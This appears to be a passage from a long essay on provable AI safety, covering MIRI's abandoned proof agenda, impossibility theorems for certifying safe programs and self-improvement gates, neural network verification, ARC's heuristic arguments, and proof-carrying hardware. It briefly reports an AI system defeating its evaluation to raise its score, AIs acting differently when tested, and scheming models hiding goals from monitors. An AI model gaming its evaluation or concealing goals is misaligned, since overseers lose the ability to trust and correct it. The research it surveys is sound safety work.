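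MIRI continued at first despite learned systems, because the plan had always been for a careful project to take a different route from everyone else. The 2017 research was an attempt to find that route. When it failed, MIRI had no alternative to the systems that companies were already building, and its theorems had nothing to apply to. Yudkowsky had told Amodei that he could accept a learned vision module inside a Friendly AI, because it would supply beliefs and not decisions. A large language model used as an agent lacks that division, because the same training shapes both what it predicts and what it does.

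### How short the time seemed

In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein thought their research would be worth doing whether smarter-than-human AI came in ten years or a hundred. Four years later, Soares wrote that "haste is essential". By 2020 he was describing a field with a deadline, where a project that moves too slowly is not worth finishing. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person expecting it to take 52.

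Forecasts like these are weak evidence by themselves, because the people polled worked together and shared many assumptions. The direction of the forecasts is easier to defend. Bourgon wrote that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected, which made it more plausible to them that AGI would need few or no new ideas.

The other two reasons also depend partly on short timelines. The mathematics was too slow only if it had to be finished by a certain date, and the opacity of neural networks would matter less if there were time to develop an alternative. This helps to explain why MIRI turned to policy. A treaty that stopped AI development for several decades would give researchers time to solve the problems of alignment, even though it would not solve any of them itself.

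One commenter on Bourgon's post thought MIRI had given up too easily, because perhaps only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach and many of them shared the same starting assumptions. The commenter compared this to the search for the ether in the late 1800s, which occupied physicists for decades. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped an assumption that nearly all of them held. Lisa Thiergart dissented inside MIRI, arguing that in the medium to long term the institute had more to offer through research than through public campaigning.

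### Critics who had doubted the plan earlier

Several people had predicted problems with the plan while MIRI was still committed to it. In October 2010, a few months after his exchange with Yudkowsky about what the proof would cover, Goertzel published a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "scary idea" was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a proof of Friendliness would very probably wipe out the human race. Goertzel said he had never seen a solid argument for this. He expected a theory of AI ethics to come from building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot helpers, and studying how they behaved.

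*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2011), by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, argued that no method was likely to guarantee Friendliness. It instead proposed ways to improve the odds, such as teaching ethics to an AI as it develops and keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow, with plenty of human involvement.

Goertzel was right that no guarantee would arrive before the machines did, but MIRI never accepted his alternative. Karnofsky suggested something similar in 2013, saying that the right laboratory was one where you could poke your AI. Yudkowsky wanted a concrete proposal for how people would supervise such an AI, so that he could "point out how it will kill you instead". He had already argued to Steinhardt that moving from weak systems to superintelligent ones changes too much at once for early tests to be a reliable guide. The two sides disagree as much as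 ever, since one of Goertzel and Pitt's nine recommendations was to develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, raised a different worry in a comment on LessWrong. He feared that somebody would prove a design safe, and the proof would turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition of safety. Such errors still happened regularly in cryptography after decades of work on proofs and definitions. Friendliness looked harder, and researchers would not have decades to practise.

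Karnofsky quoted the comment in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* in May 2012 and thought it understated the danger. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 percent if the institute switched on its AI, even after a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its formal argument that the AI was Friendly. He preferred a "tool" that works like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

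MIRI more or less conceded Dai's point in its 2013 post on proofs. It never learned how often the mistake would occur, because nobody produced a proof of Friendliness that could contain it. Dai's remark about the missing decades fits the later explanations best. Eight years later, Soares gave the shortage of time as a reason for stopping.

Yudkowsky did not accept Karnofsky's proposal for a tool AI. In his fullest reply, recorded in Open Philanthropy's transcript, he argued that a planner able to design a way of curing malaria is already searching for actions that lead to a goal, and that its plans would be too complicated for people to check. Its design for a protein factory might include a small AI, clearly labelled as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator". Amodei expected that good tools for inspecting the system would catch this. Yudkowsky agreed that the whole problem would be easier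 if AI turned out to be much more transparent than he feared. Their main disagreement was therefore over how transparent AI would be, a question that experiments could help to answer.

Karnofsky also thought that the problem was too big for one small team and needed a field the size of string theory. Muehlhauser said the general objection that a nonprofit could hardly finish before everyone else built AGI was "quite a reasonable one". Yudkowsky would have welcomed a larger field, but he couldn't see how the whole world could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody building an unfriendly one about five years earlier. In 2022 he moved closer to Karnofsky on the size of the effort, writing that in a world on course to survive, the work would have started earlier and half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead.

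Goertzel, Dai and Karnofsky all doubted that people could guarantee a good outcome, and Dai and Karnofsky particularly doubted that anyone could write down the right goal. None of them based his argument on the possibility that the first powerful systems would have no written goal. The machine learning researchers of 2013, including Steinhardt, came closer to what happened on that point.

### Too hard in the time left

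Yudkowsky argued that humanity is failing at alignment, but he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared the missing knowledge to a discovery about neural networks. For decades, most researchers built them with a complicated function called a sigmoid, which made large networks hard to train. The function that eventually worked better just turns negative numbers into zero. He expected the solutions to alignment to look equally simple in hindsight, but people would have to manage without them on their first attempt, when a failure could kill everyone.

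He had made much the same distinction in 2013. An AI that answers questions and has no goals of its own would, he guessed, take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. He called such a system safe but hard to make, and soon afterwards remarked, "There are very few things I think we couldn't do in 200 years." (Mathematicians have also proved limits on what any program can certify about another, but those results played no part in MIRI's explanations.)

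Between 2013 and 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky greatly lowered the standard of safety he asked for. In 2013, he told Steinhardt that a Friendly AI project would aim for a 99.99999 percent chance of success, because a team able to reach 90 percent could reach the rest with a little more effort. In 2022, he said that he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people, and that he was not asking for "provable" alignment. He was pessimistic about every available method, not proof in particular, because he thought none would meet even this standard, which was far below the one the proofs were meant to meet.

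The proponents also kept several of the beliefs that had led them to seek proofs. In 2018 Soares listed the murder-pill argument among MIRI's achievements because it showed that an AI with stable good goals was at least possible in theory. In 2022 Yudkowsky still held that the world corrects false beliefs but not bad values, and that many different sets of goals would be stable once a capable mind had them.

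Soares thought it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence, according to a footnote in Bourgon's update. He and Yudkowsky wanted people to stop working on alignment and first enhance human intelligence, perhaps by running human minds on computers, so that the enhanced humans could take up the problem.

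## Theorems on the impossibility of certifying safety

MIRI's leaders gave up because they expected to run out of time, not because anyone had proved their aim impossible. Others have claimed such proofs, several in 2026. Most of these start from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop.

### No program can check all the others

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If some program H could, someone could write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. It would loop forever if H predicted it would stop, and stop if H predicted it would loop.

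The same problem affects safety. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether that program will ever open a certain dam. To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, without any connection to the outside world.
2. Open the dam.

The new program opens the dam exactly when T stops on I. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it can't exist. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalizes this. If a property concerns only what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, which a checker can easily determine.

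Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) published the best-known application to advanced AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. They used the two-step program above, replacing the dam with an instruction that harms humans. They assumed that a superintelligent program could simulate any other program, and that its input, the state of the world, could be arbitrarily complex. They concluded that nobody can compute whether it is safe to let such a program act.

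That conclusion does not follow from the ability to simulate alone. An interpreter that can run any code but has no connection to the dam will never open it, and the proof can be short. Alfonseca and colleagues' own argument relies on such isolation, because running T in the first step must do no harm.

### The reply from programs designed to be verified

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* received a lot of press attention after a journal published it in 2021. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge gave the standard answer in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write programs to be easy to verify,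 as chip designers do. Yudkowsky had pointed to chip designers in 2005, when the same objection came up on the SL4 mailing list.

The journal version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), had already argued that methods for restricted classes of programs would be useless, because an AI able to help with epidemics or poverty would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. But programs written in a general language can still be verifiable, and engineers have verified an operating system written in one. The paper also concluded that any test for harmful machines must have at least a small error rate. This is true of a checker that must give a verdict on every program, but a checker that may return "don't know" can avoid errors altogether.

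The reply is logically correct, but it shows only that Rice's theorem leaves room for a provably safe AI, not that anyone can build one. Harm to humans isn't a single instruction that a checker can look for, and even a short program with a clear specification can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved.

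A careful engineer would not write that program. The reply therefore depends on whether people can prove that some highly capable AI is safe, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on that. Companies now make their most capable systems by training neural networks, which nobody designs with a proof in mind.

### Shane Legg's two arguments

If a theorem covers each program individually, designers cannot avoid it by choosing a particular program. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved such a theorem about programs that predict sequences of 0s and 1s in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He counted a predictor as successful on a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He measured the complexity of a sequence or a program by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

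Every predictor fails on some fairly simple sequence. A short program can run the predictor and output the opposite of each prediction, producing a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. This sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more.

Suppose a consistent proof system could prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. Someone could then write a program that searches the system's proofs until it finds one like this and outputs the predictor. The program needs only the system's rules and the number one million, which might take a thousand bits. The predictor would therefore have a complexity of about a thousand, but learning all those sequences requires a complexity of about a million. So the system cannot prove this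 of any predictor, although predictors this powerful exist. Legg estimated that for reasonable systems the limit is a sequence complexity of around 1,000.

Legg's theorem is about how powerful a predictor is, whereas the safety property Yudkowsky wanted to prove was about what an AI tries to do. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs that compare predictors, such as a proof that a faster successor makes the same predictions as its predecessor. The difficulty also disappears if there is a suitable limit on how long the sequences take to compute, because one simple predictor can then learn them all.

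In the same year, Legg sketched an argument on his blog that Friendly AI itself was unprovable. According to a post on the blog Nintil, the sketch turned out not to be solid, and the post's author added in the comments that it was independent of the proved result. As another commenter there remembered the argument, a proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would include a proof that it is powerful, which Gödel-style reasoning rules out. The commenter also pointed out a gap in this argument, since a proof could assume that the AI is powerful and show only that it is safe if so.

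*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) has a similar gap. It considers records of an AI's behaviour, each containing an input, the AI's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. Hasan assumes that, for infinitely many lengths, at least some fixed fraction of all possible records of that length comply. Some complying records must then be about as complex as their length allows. He proves that for any sound proof system and every sufficiently large n, the system can't prove of any record that it "complies and has complexity above n". The proof is essentially Legg's, with records in place of predictors.

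Hasan concluded that no fixed verifier can certify all the complying records above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow. Suppose the policy requires only that a record's first bit be 0. Half of all records comply, so his assumption holds, and a verifier can certify every one of them by reading a single bit. It can't prove how complex the rest of the record is, but it doesn't need to. Hasan recommended that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That may be a good idea, but if his conclusion were true, this method would fail too, because a fixed verifier would still have to accept the attached proofs.

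### What a finite rulebook leaves out

Pérez-Acle's paper, from November 2026, asks what a gatekeeper can certify when it knows the rules exactly, can read a program's code, and can take as long as it likes. The gatekeeper has two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict must come with a certificate, a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check. The programs may run forever and use unlimited memory. Pérez-Acle considered three rules:

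| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret bit is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

The number of steps after which a program takes the forbidden action certifies a violation of the first rule. Compliance has no such certificate in general, because a program that runs T and then opens the dam complies only if T never stops. Under the second rule, even a leak can be impossible to confirm. If a program has published something for one value of the secret and nothing yet for the other, the second run may just be slow and publish the same thing later.

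Every sound rulebook also fails to certify some safe program not much longer than itself. The program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and opens the dam if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its certifier.

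These results still hold when engineers design programs to be verified, but their effect is then to create extra work. Pérez-Acle proved that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, though the list may leave out other safe programs. For example, the Linux tool eBPF admits an extension to the operating system's core only if it can prove the extension safe. Someone who wants to run a rejected program has to rewrite it.

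Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which only about 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest he tried, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length he tried. These results give little assurance about self-improving AI, because its rewrites are not random. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, sometimes raised its score by defeating its evaluation, although no one had asked it to.

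### Programs that judge their own replacements

Two 2026 papers deal directly with self-improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) studies a gate, a program that must always finish and either accept or reject a proposed replacement for the current agent. In the paper's simplest model, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. The paper proves that no gate can accept every replacement that improves the score and reject all the rest.

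Suppose the current agent scores 0. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself, outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues acknowledged that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but they extended it in several ways:

- A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals fails too, even if it can read the code that generates the list.
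- Tossing coins doesn't help. If a gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and take the majority verdict.
- Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists.

The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a human, since a human is not a program of this kind.

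Either guarantee is possible alone, but not both together. A gate that rejects everything never lets a bad change through, and a gate that requires a proof of improvement can allow some good ones. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has such a gate. Moser and colleagues showed that it must miss infinitely many improvements, partly because proving an improvement can require proving that the current program never stops. This loss is tolerable for goal stability, since an AI that skips a good rewrite keeps its goals. Löb's theorem is a more serious obstacle to the design, because it limits what an agent can prove about an equal successor even when both were designed to be verified.

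The other paper, from June, claims much more. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) represents self-modification as a fixed rule that turns each program into its successor. The successor's behaviour may depend only on what the original computes, not on how its code is written. The paper assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program also has an unsafe successor. It proves that, under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its successor have the same safety status.

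From this he concluded that no algorithm can decide whether the successor of a program already known to be safe will also be safe. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers at most one. If the current program is safe, its successor is always unsafe, so an algorithm that always prints "no" is correct. It is undecidable whether the current program is safe, but he assumed that this was already known.

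Other rules of self-modification make the question undecidable, for example one where the successor's safety depends on whether some unrelated program stops. But Gumbau Mezquita is wrong to claim more broadly that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose a program answers every input with a number, and adds 1 to all its answers each time it rewrites itself. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every version will answer every input. An engineer who can choose the rule of self-modification can choose one like this, though nobody knows how much useful self-improvement such rules would allow.

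### What time limits recover

Powell (2009) pointed out on SL4 that the halting problem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because they have finite memory and people rarely let a program run forever. A machine with N possible states either stops within N steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever, provided nothing outside interferes.

Gumbau Mezquita objected that although one finite machine can be checked in principle, no algorithm can certify a property across all finite machines, and a self-modifying AI might become any of them. But an AI that rewrites itself on fixed hardware remains a single finite machine, because its code is part of the machine's memory. His objection is stronger if the AI can keep adding hardware.

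In practice, checking every state can take too long. A machine with only 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ states, and stepping through them at a billion a second would take some 40 trillion years. Pérez-Acle proved that no shortcut works for every program. Any checker that always correctly determines whether a program breaks a rule within T steps must spend roughly T steps on some program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A proof can still be much faster for a program designed to have one.

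Moser and colleagues analyzed a bounded gate, which gives each candidate T steps to produce its answer, considers a fixed number of proposals, and limits the time for generating each one. The gate tries every proposal, so it always finds an improvement if the proposals include one, and it never accepts a candidate that isn't an improvement within the time limit. The self-referring candidate no longer works because running the gate inside itself takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues also wrote versions of this proof and of the two main impossibility proofs in Lean.

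These guarantees apply to the score within the time limit, which may not be the score that people care about. Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which the first score rises every time while the second falls. With ten tasks, it goes like this:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks solved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
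| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another. The gate is right every time about the score it measures, but after five updates the agent can do only half of what it could at the start. None of the candidates refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Retesting the agents with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommended doing this from time to time. They did not establish how quickly the two scores could diverge if the program that proposes updates adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

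## What can be proved about a trained neural network

The halting problem doesn't prevent analysis of one pass through a neural network, because the network does a fixed number of simple calculations and then stops. Anyone with the network's file can also read its learned numbers, called parameters. But unlike a Gödel machine's axioms, those numbers don't include a stated goal.

Researchers who verify networks therefore choose a region of possible inputs and a limit on the output, then try to prove that every input in the region produces an output within the limit. For an image classifier, the region might contain every version of one photograph in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount, and the researchers would try to prove that the network gives all of them the same label. Testing a million versions wouldn't prove this, because the region contains far more.

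### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Its two neurons compute

a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, 1 − x),

and its output is y = a + b. Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true, since y is always exactly 1.

*Interval arithmetic* replaces each number with the lowest and highest values it could have. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores that a and b depend on the same x and can't both be 1 at once.

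Splitting the input range in half completes the proof. If x is between 0 and 0.5, then a is at most 0.5 and b is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same limit.

Now add a layer between the neurons and the output:

a′ = max(0, 2a + b − 1) and b′ = max(0, a + 2b − 1).

Because a + b is always 1, the new layer just copies a and b, and the output is still 1. But interval arithmetic allows a′ to reach 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, and b′ too, so the limit on the output rises to 4. More layers of the same kind make it worse:

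| Extra layers | True output | Interval for the output | Equal pieces of the input range needed to prove y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 to 59,050 | 118,098 |

This network has a single input. A small color image has 3,072, and merely halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

Better methods track how each neuron depends on the input. If we record that a = x and b = 1 − x, the x cancels and y = 1 at any depth. This is easy here because neither neuron ever replaces a negative number with 0. When a neuron might or might not do so, the verifier can enclose its output between two straight lines, which loosens the result, or treat the two cases separately. Fifty uncertain neurons could require 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion, although good tools rule out most of them early. The textbook *Introduction to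 Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" because their bounds are too loose, but says they work well in practice.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

An annual competition tests what such methods can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved the property in 1,982 of the main track's 3,373 problems and found a counterexample in 1,182. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code.

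One of the oldest tests uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has five inputs and 300 neurons. When researchers first checked these networks, some checks took days and a few never finished. In 2026 the competition winner settled all 186 problems, with a limit of about two minutes each, and found that the network violated the property in 47 of them.

The largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties tested on it. Some concerned changes to a single pixel and others changes to the whole image. But size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with only about 70,000 parameters each, the winner proved 123 of 200 properties. Transformers, the type of network used for language models, have more complicated operations than VGG16. The two tested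 here classify just 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and the properties allowed each color value to change by only one step out of 255.

A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but these reports may not be reliable. The organizers penalized ACT for ten answers on other tests. The designers of the transformer test had also removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported a proof. Even the winner made one error, on a test with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and another leading tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 answers penalized. Most entrants report a verdict without a formal proof that a separate program could check, though Ladner and colleagues hope to require such proofs eventually.

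Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best language models, but GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than a thousand times as many as VGG16 and about two million times as many as the vision transformers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that these verification methods still work only for small networks, but predicts that they will eventually verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

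Choosing the region is also harder for text. A tiny change to every pixel leaves a cat looking like a cat, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. The competition's main language test avoids this problem by verifying only a small classifier, not the language model that supplies its inputs. The language model turns sentences, such as different ways of asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, into lists of 30 numbers. The classifier, a separate network with about 4,000 parameters, then labels the lists. The tools try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box that contains all the rewordings of a sentence. The property failed in 662 of 1,080 cases, although some of those failures may involve lists that no real sentence would produce.

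### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

All these properties are local, since they cover a limited region such as the surroundings of one image. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. The proofs use *mechanistic interpretability*, which means working out from a network's parameters what algorithm it has learned.

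"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, few enough to try them all. On average the networks were right 99.92 percent of the time.

The networks had all learned much the same method. A transformer has a step called attention, which sets how much weight each part of the input gets. These networks gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so 60 got over 200,000 times as much as 50. They then copied the number with the most weight.

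Knowing how the network finds the largest number makes a proof shorter. The network's output depends on a weighted average, so a mixture of 5s and 9s can't push it further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. If the network returns 60 for 5, 5, 60, 17 and for 9, 9, 60, 17, it will also return 60 for 5, 9, 60, 17. A proof therefore needs to cover only inputs with at most three different numbers. Even shorter proofs use more of what is known about how the network works, for example by treating attention as if it depended only on a number's size.

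| What the proof uses | Calculation steps | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it tries every input) | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's overall structure | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation, in the best short proof | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof is comparatively little shorter than the middle one, and its guarantee is another 25 points lower. The guarantees fall even though the networks' accuracy doesn't change, because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the parameters, and a proof has to cover the worst way these could combine.

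A hundred errors of 0.01, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 0.1, but in the worst case they add up to 1. The gap grows when errors multiply through several steps. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to make proofs about large networks short.

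Compact proofs can also test how good an explanation of a network is. Gross and colleagues found that when an explanation matched a network more closely, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees. An explanation that merely sounds right will not produce a short proof with a tight bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and cites later work on it by Wu and by Jaburi.

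### Arguments that can be revised

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, funded the work on compact proofs. ARC describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, but it considers proof too strict a standard to be feasible for large networks. It is instead developing *heuristic arguments*, which are estimates that start from the assumption that quantities are unrelated and are revised when someone finds a connection.

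Suppose two neurons are each active on 10 percent of inputs, and the network does something dangerous only when both are active. If the neurons are unrelated, both are active on 1 percent of inputs. If someone then notices from the parameters that both respond to the same word, the estimate might rise to 10 percent. A proof would have to allow for 10 percent from the start unless it ruled out every such connection. A heuristic argument can ignore small irregularities that have no reason to combine, but it can be wrong.

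In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave this research a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as outperforming random sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the outcomes. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton explained the conjecture behind the goal, the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that people should be able to use the network's structure to estimate anything they can estimate by sampling, at least as well.

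An estimate from a network's parameters doesn't require anyone to run the network until it fails. This advantage would matter most for disasters too rare to show up in tests. An AI might also behave differently when it recognizes a test.

ARC's clearest success so far came in May 2026. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for simple layered networks with random parameters. The method starts with a description of all the inputs together, including their average, their spread and how they vary with one another. It then works out how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network.

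For a network with n neurons in each layer, sampling needs about n²/ε² steps to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs about n/ε² steps if the number of layers is fixed, n is large and ε is small enough. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, some versions were over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and their advantage grew as the events became rarer.

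These networks are untrained, though. The theorem limits the average error over random choices of parameters, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular network, and training makes parameters far from random. The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, and says it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained ones. Christiano, who is again ARC's executive director, called the plan "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

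*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, examines the plan's difficulties. It includes a worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well while secretly pursuing another goal. An explanation of limited size has to omit most of a network's details. A hidden goal may contribute nothing to the model's training performance, so an explanation of that performance could omit the goal too. ARC replied in 2026 that its answers had become much clearer over the past year, though not necessarily more comforting.

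### No formula for benevolence

Even if these technical problems were solved and a tool could prove any true statement about any network, someone would still have to give it a statement to prove. For the aircraft networks, engineers can write one in terms of distances, speeds and turns. For a photograph, they can avoid defining "cat" by taking a person's label for one picture and assuming that it still applies after tiny changes. Neither method gives a formula for "benevolent", and kind acts vary too much to be treated as tiny changes to a single example.

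The same difficulty affects heuristic arguments. Wu and colleagues expect methods like theirs to apply where people can formally specify both the inputs and what counts as a failure, such as in board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments. A complete explanation of a network might let people predict that it will delete a company's files. Whether this would be helpful or disastrous depends on what the company wanted, and the network's parameters don't contain that information.

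People can specify some narrower rules, such as never sending data to an unapproved address. Proving that a system obeys this rule would be valuable, but the system could still do great harm in ways the rule allows.

The competition's new format, introduced in 2026, allows a property to mention two networks. An engineer could therefore try to prove goal stability without naming the goal, by showing that a successor gives nearly the same outputs as its predecessor. This requirement would preserve the first network's behavior, including its mistakes, and would rule out most improvements, because a more capable successor has to act differently at least some of the time. To allow useful changes and forbid harmful ones, the engineer would need to state which differences matter.

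## Guaranteed safe AI compared with provably Friendly AI

A proof about a network's outputs doesn't cover the effects of those outputs. The same paragraph of chemistry might help one reader make a medicine and another make a poison. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed extending proofs to these effects by adding a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings. Their two main proposals are called *provably safe AI* and *guaranteed safe AI*. In *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro describe the first as one strategy within the broader family of guaranteed safe AI.

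### Hardware that runs only proved code

The MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro set out the more demanding plan in *Provably safe systems* (2023). In his 2007 paper on AI drives, Omohundro thought people would have to rely on an AI's goals for safety. The 2023 plan instead relies on the machines an AI needs in order to act.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal relies mainly on *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in 1998. Each program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain rules. Special hardware checks the proof and blocks any program without one. Similar checks could control drones, chip factories and machines that make DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro call the rules for such a device a *provable contract*. A *meta-contract* sets the conditions for changing those rules, such as a vote.

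They apply this to a scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. The design program would release only designs with a proof of safety, the computer chips would not run uncertified programs, and neither the DNA machine nor the drones would start without a proof. Any one of these checks could stop the attack.

The proofs can come from an untrusted AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python. Proofs are easier to find if they can be split into parts. Searching for a string of 40 zeros and ones covers about a trillion possibilities, but searching for two strings of 20 separately covers only about two million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to learn to split proofs in this way and soon overtake people at verifying programs.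 Proof search has since improved, and by late 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

They expected the deployed programs to be ordinary code, because they considered neural networks too messy to verify. A network would learn how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite what it had learned as code. The code wouldn't have to match the network exactly, so it could leave out the small irregularities that weakened Gross and colleagues' short proofs. But nobody has rewritten a large language model this way, and the most capable systems are still neural networks.

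The paper's subtitle calls this plan "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for this claim relies on Gödel's *completeness theorem*, which states that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro inferred that if a computer system has no proof of safety, there must be some way to make it unsafe, and a powerful AI might find it.

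This is correct for a closed machine with finite memory and a complete description, though the proof might have to list every state of the machine. But for a machine that interacts with the world, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow some harmful situation, which may be impossible in reality. For example, without an axiom stating that people can't walk through steel, no one can prove that a bank vault is secure, even if it is.

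### World model, specification and verifier

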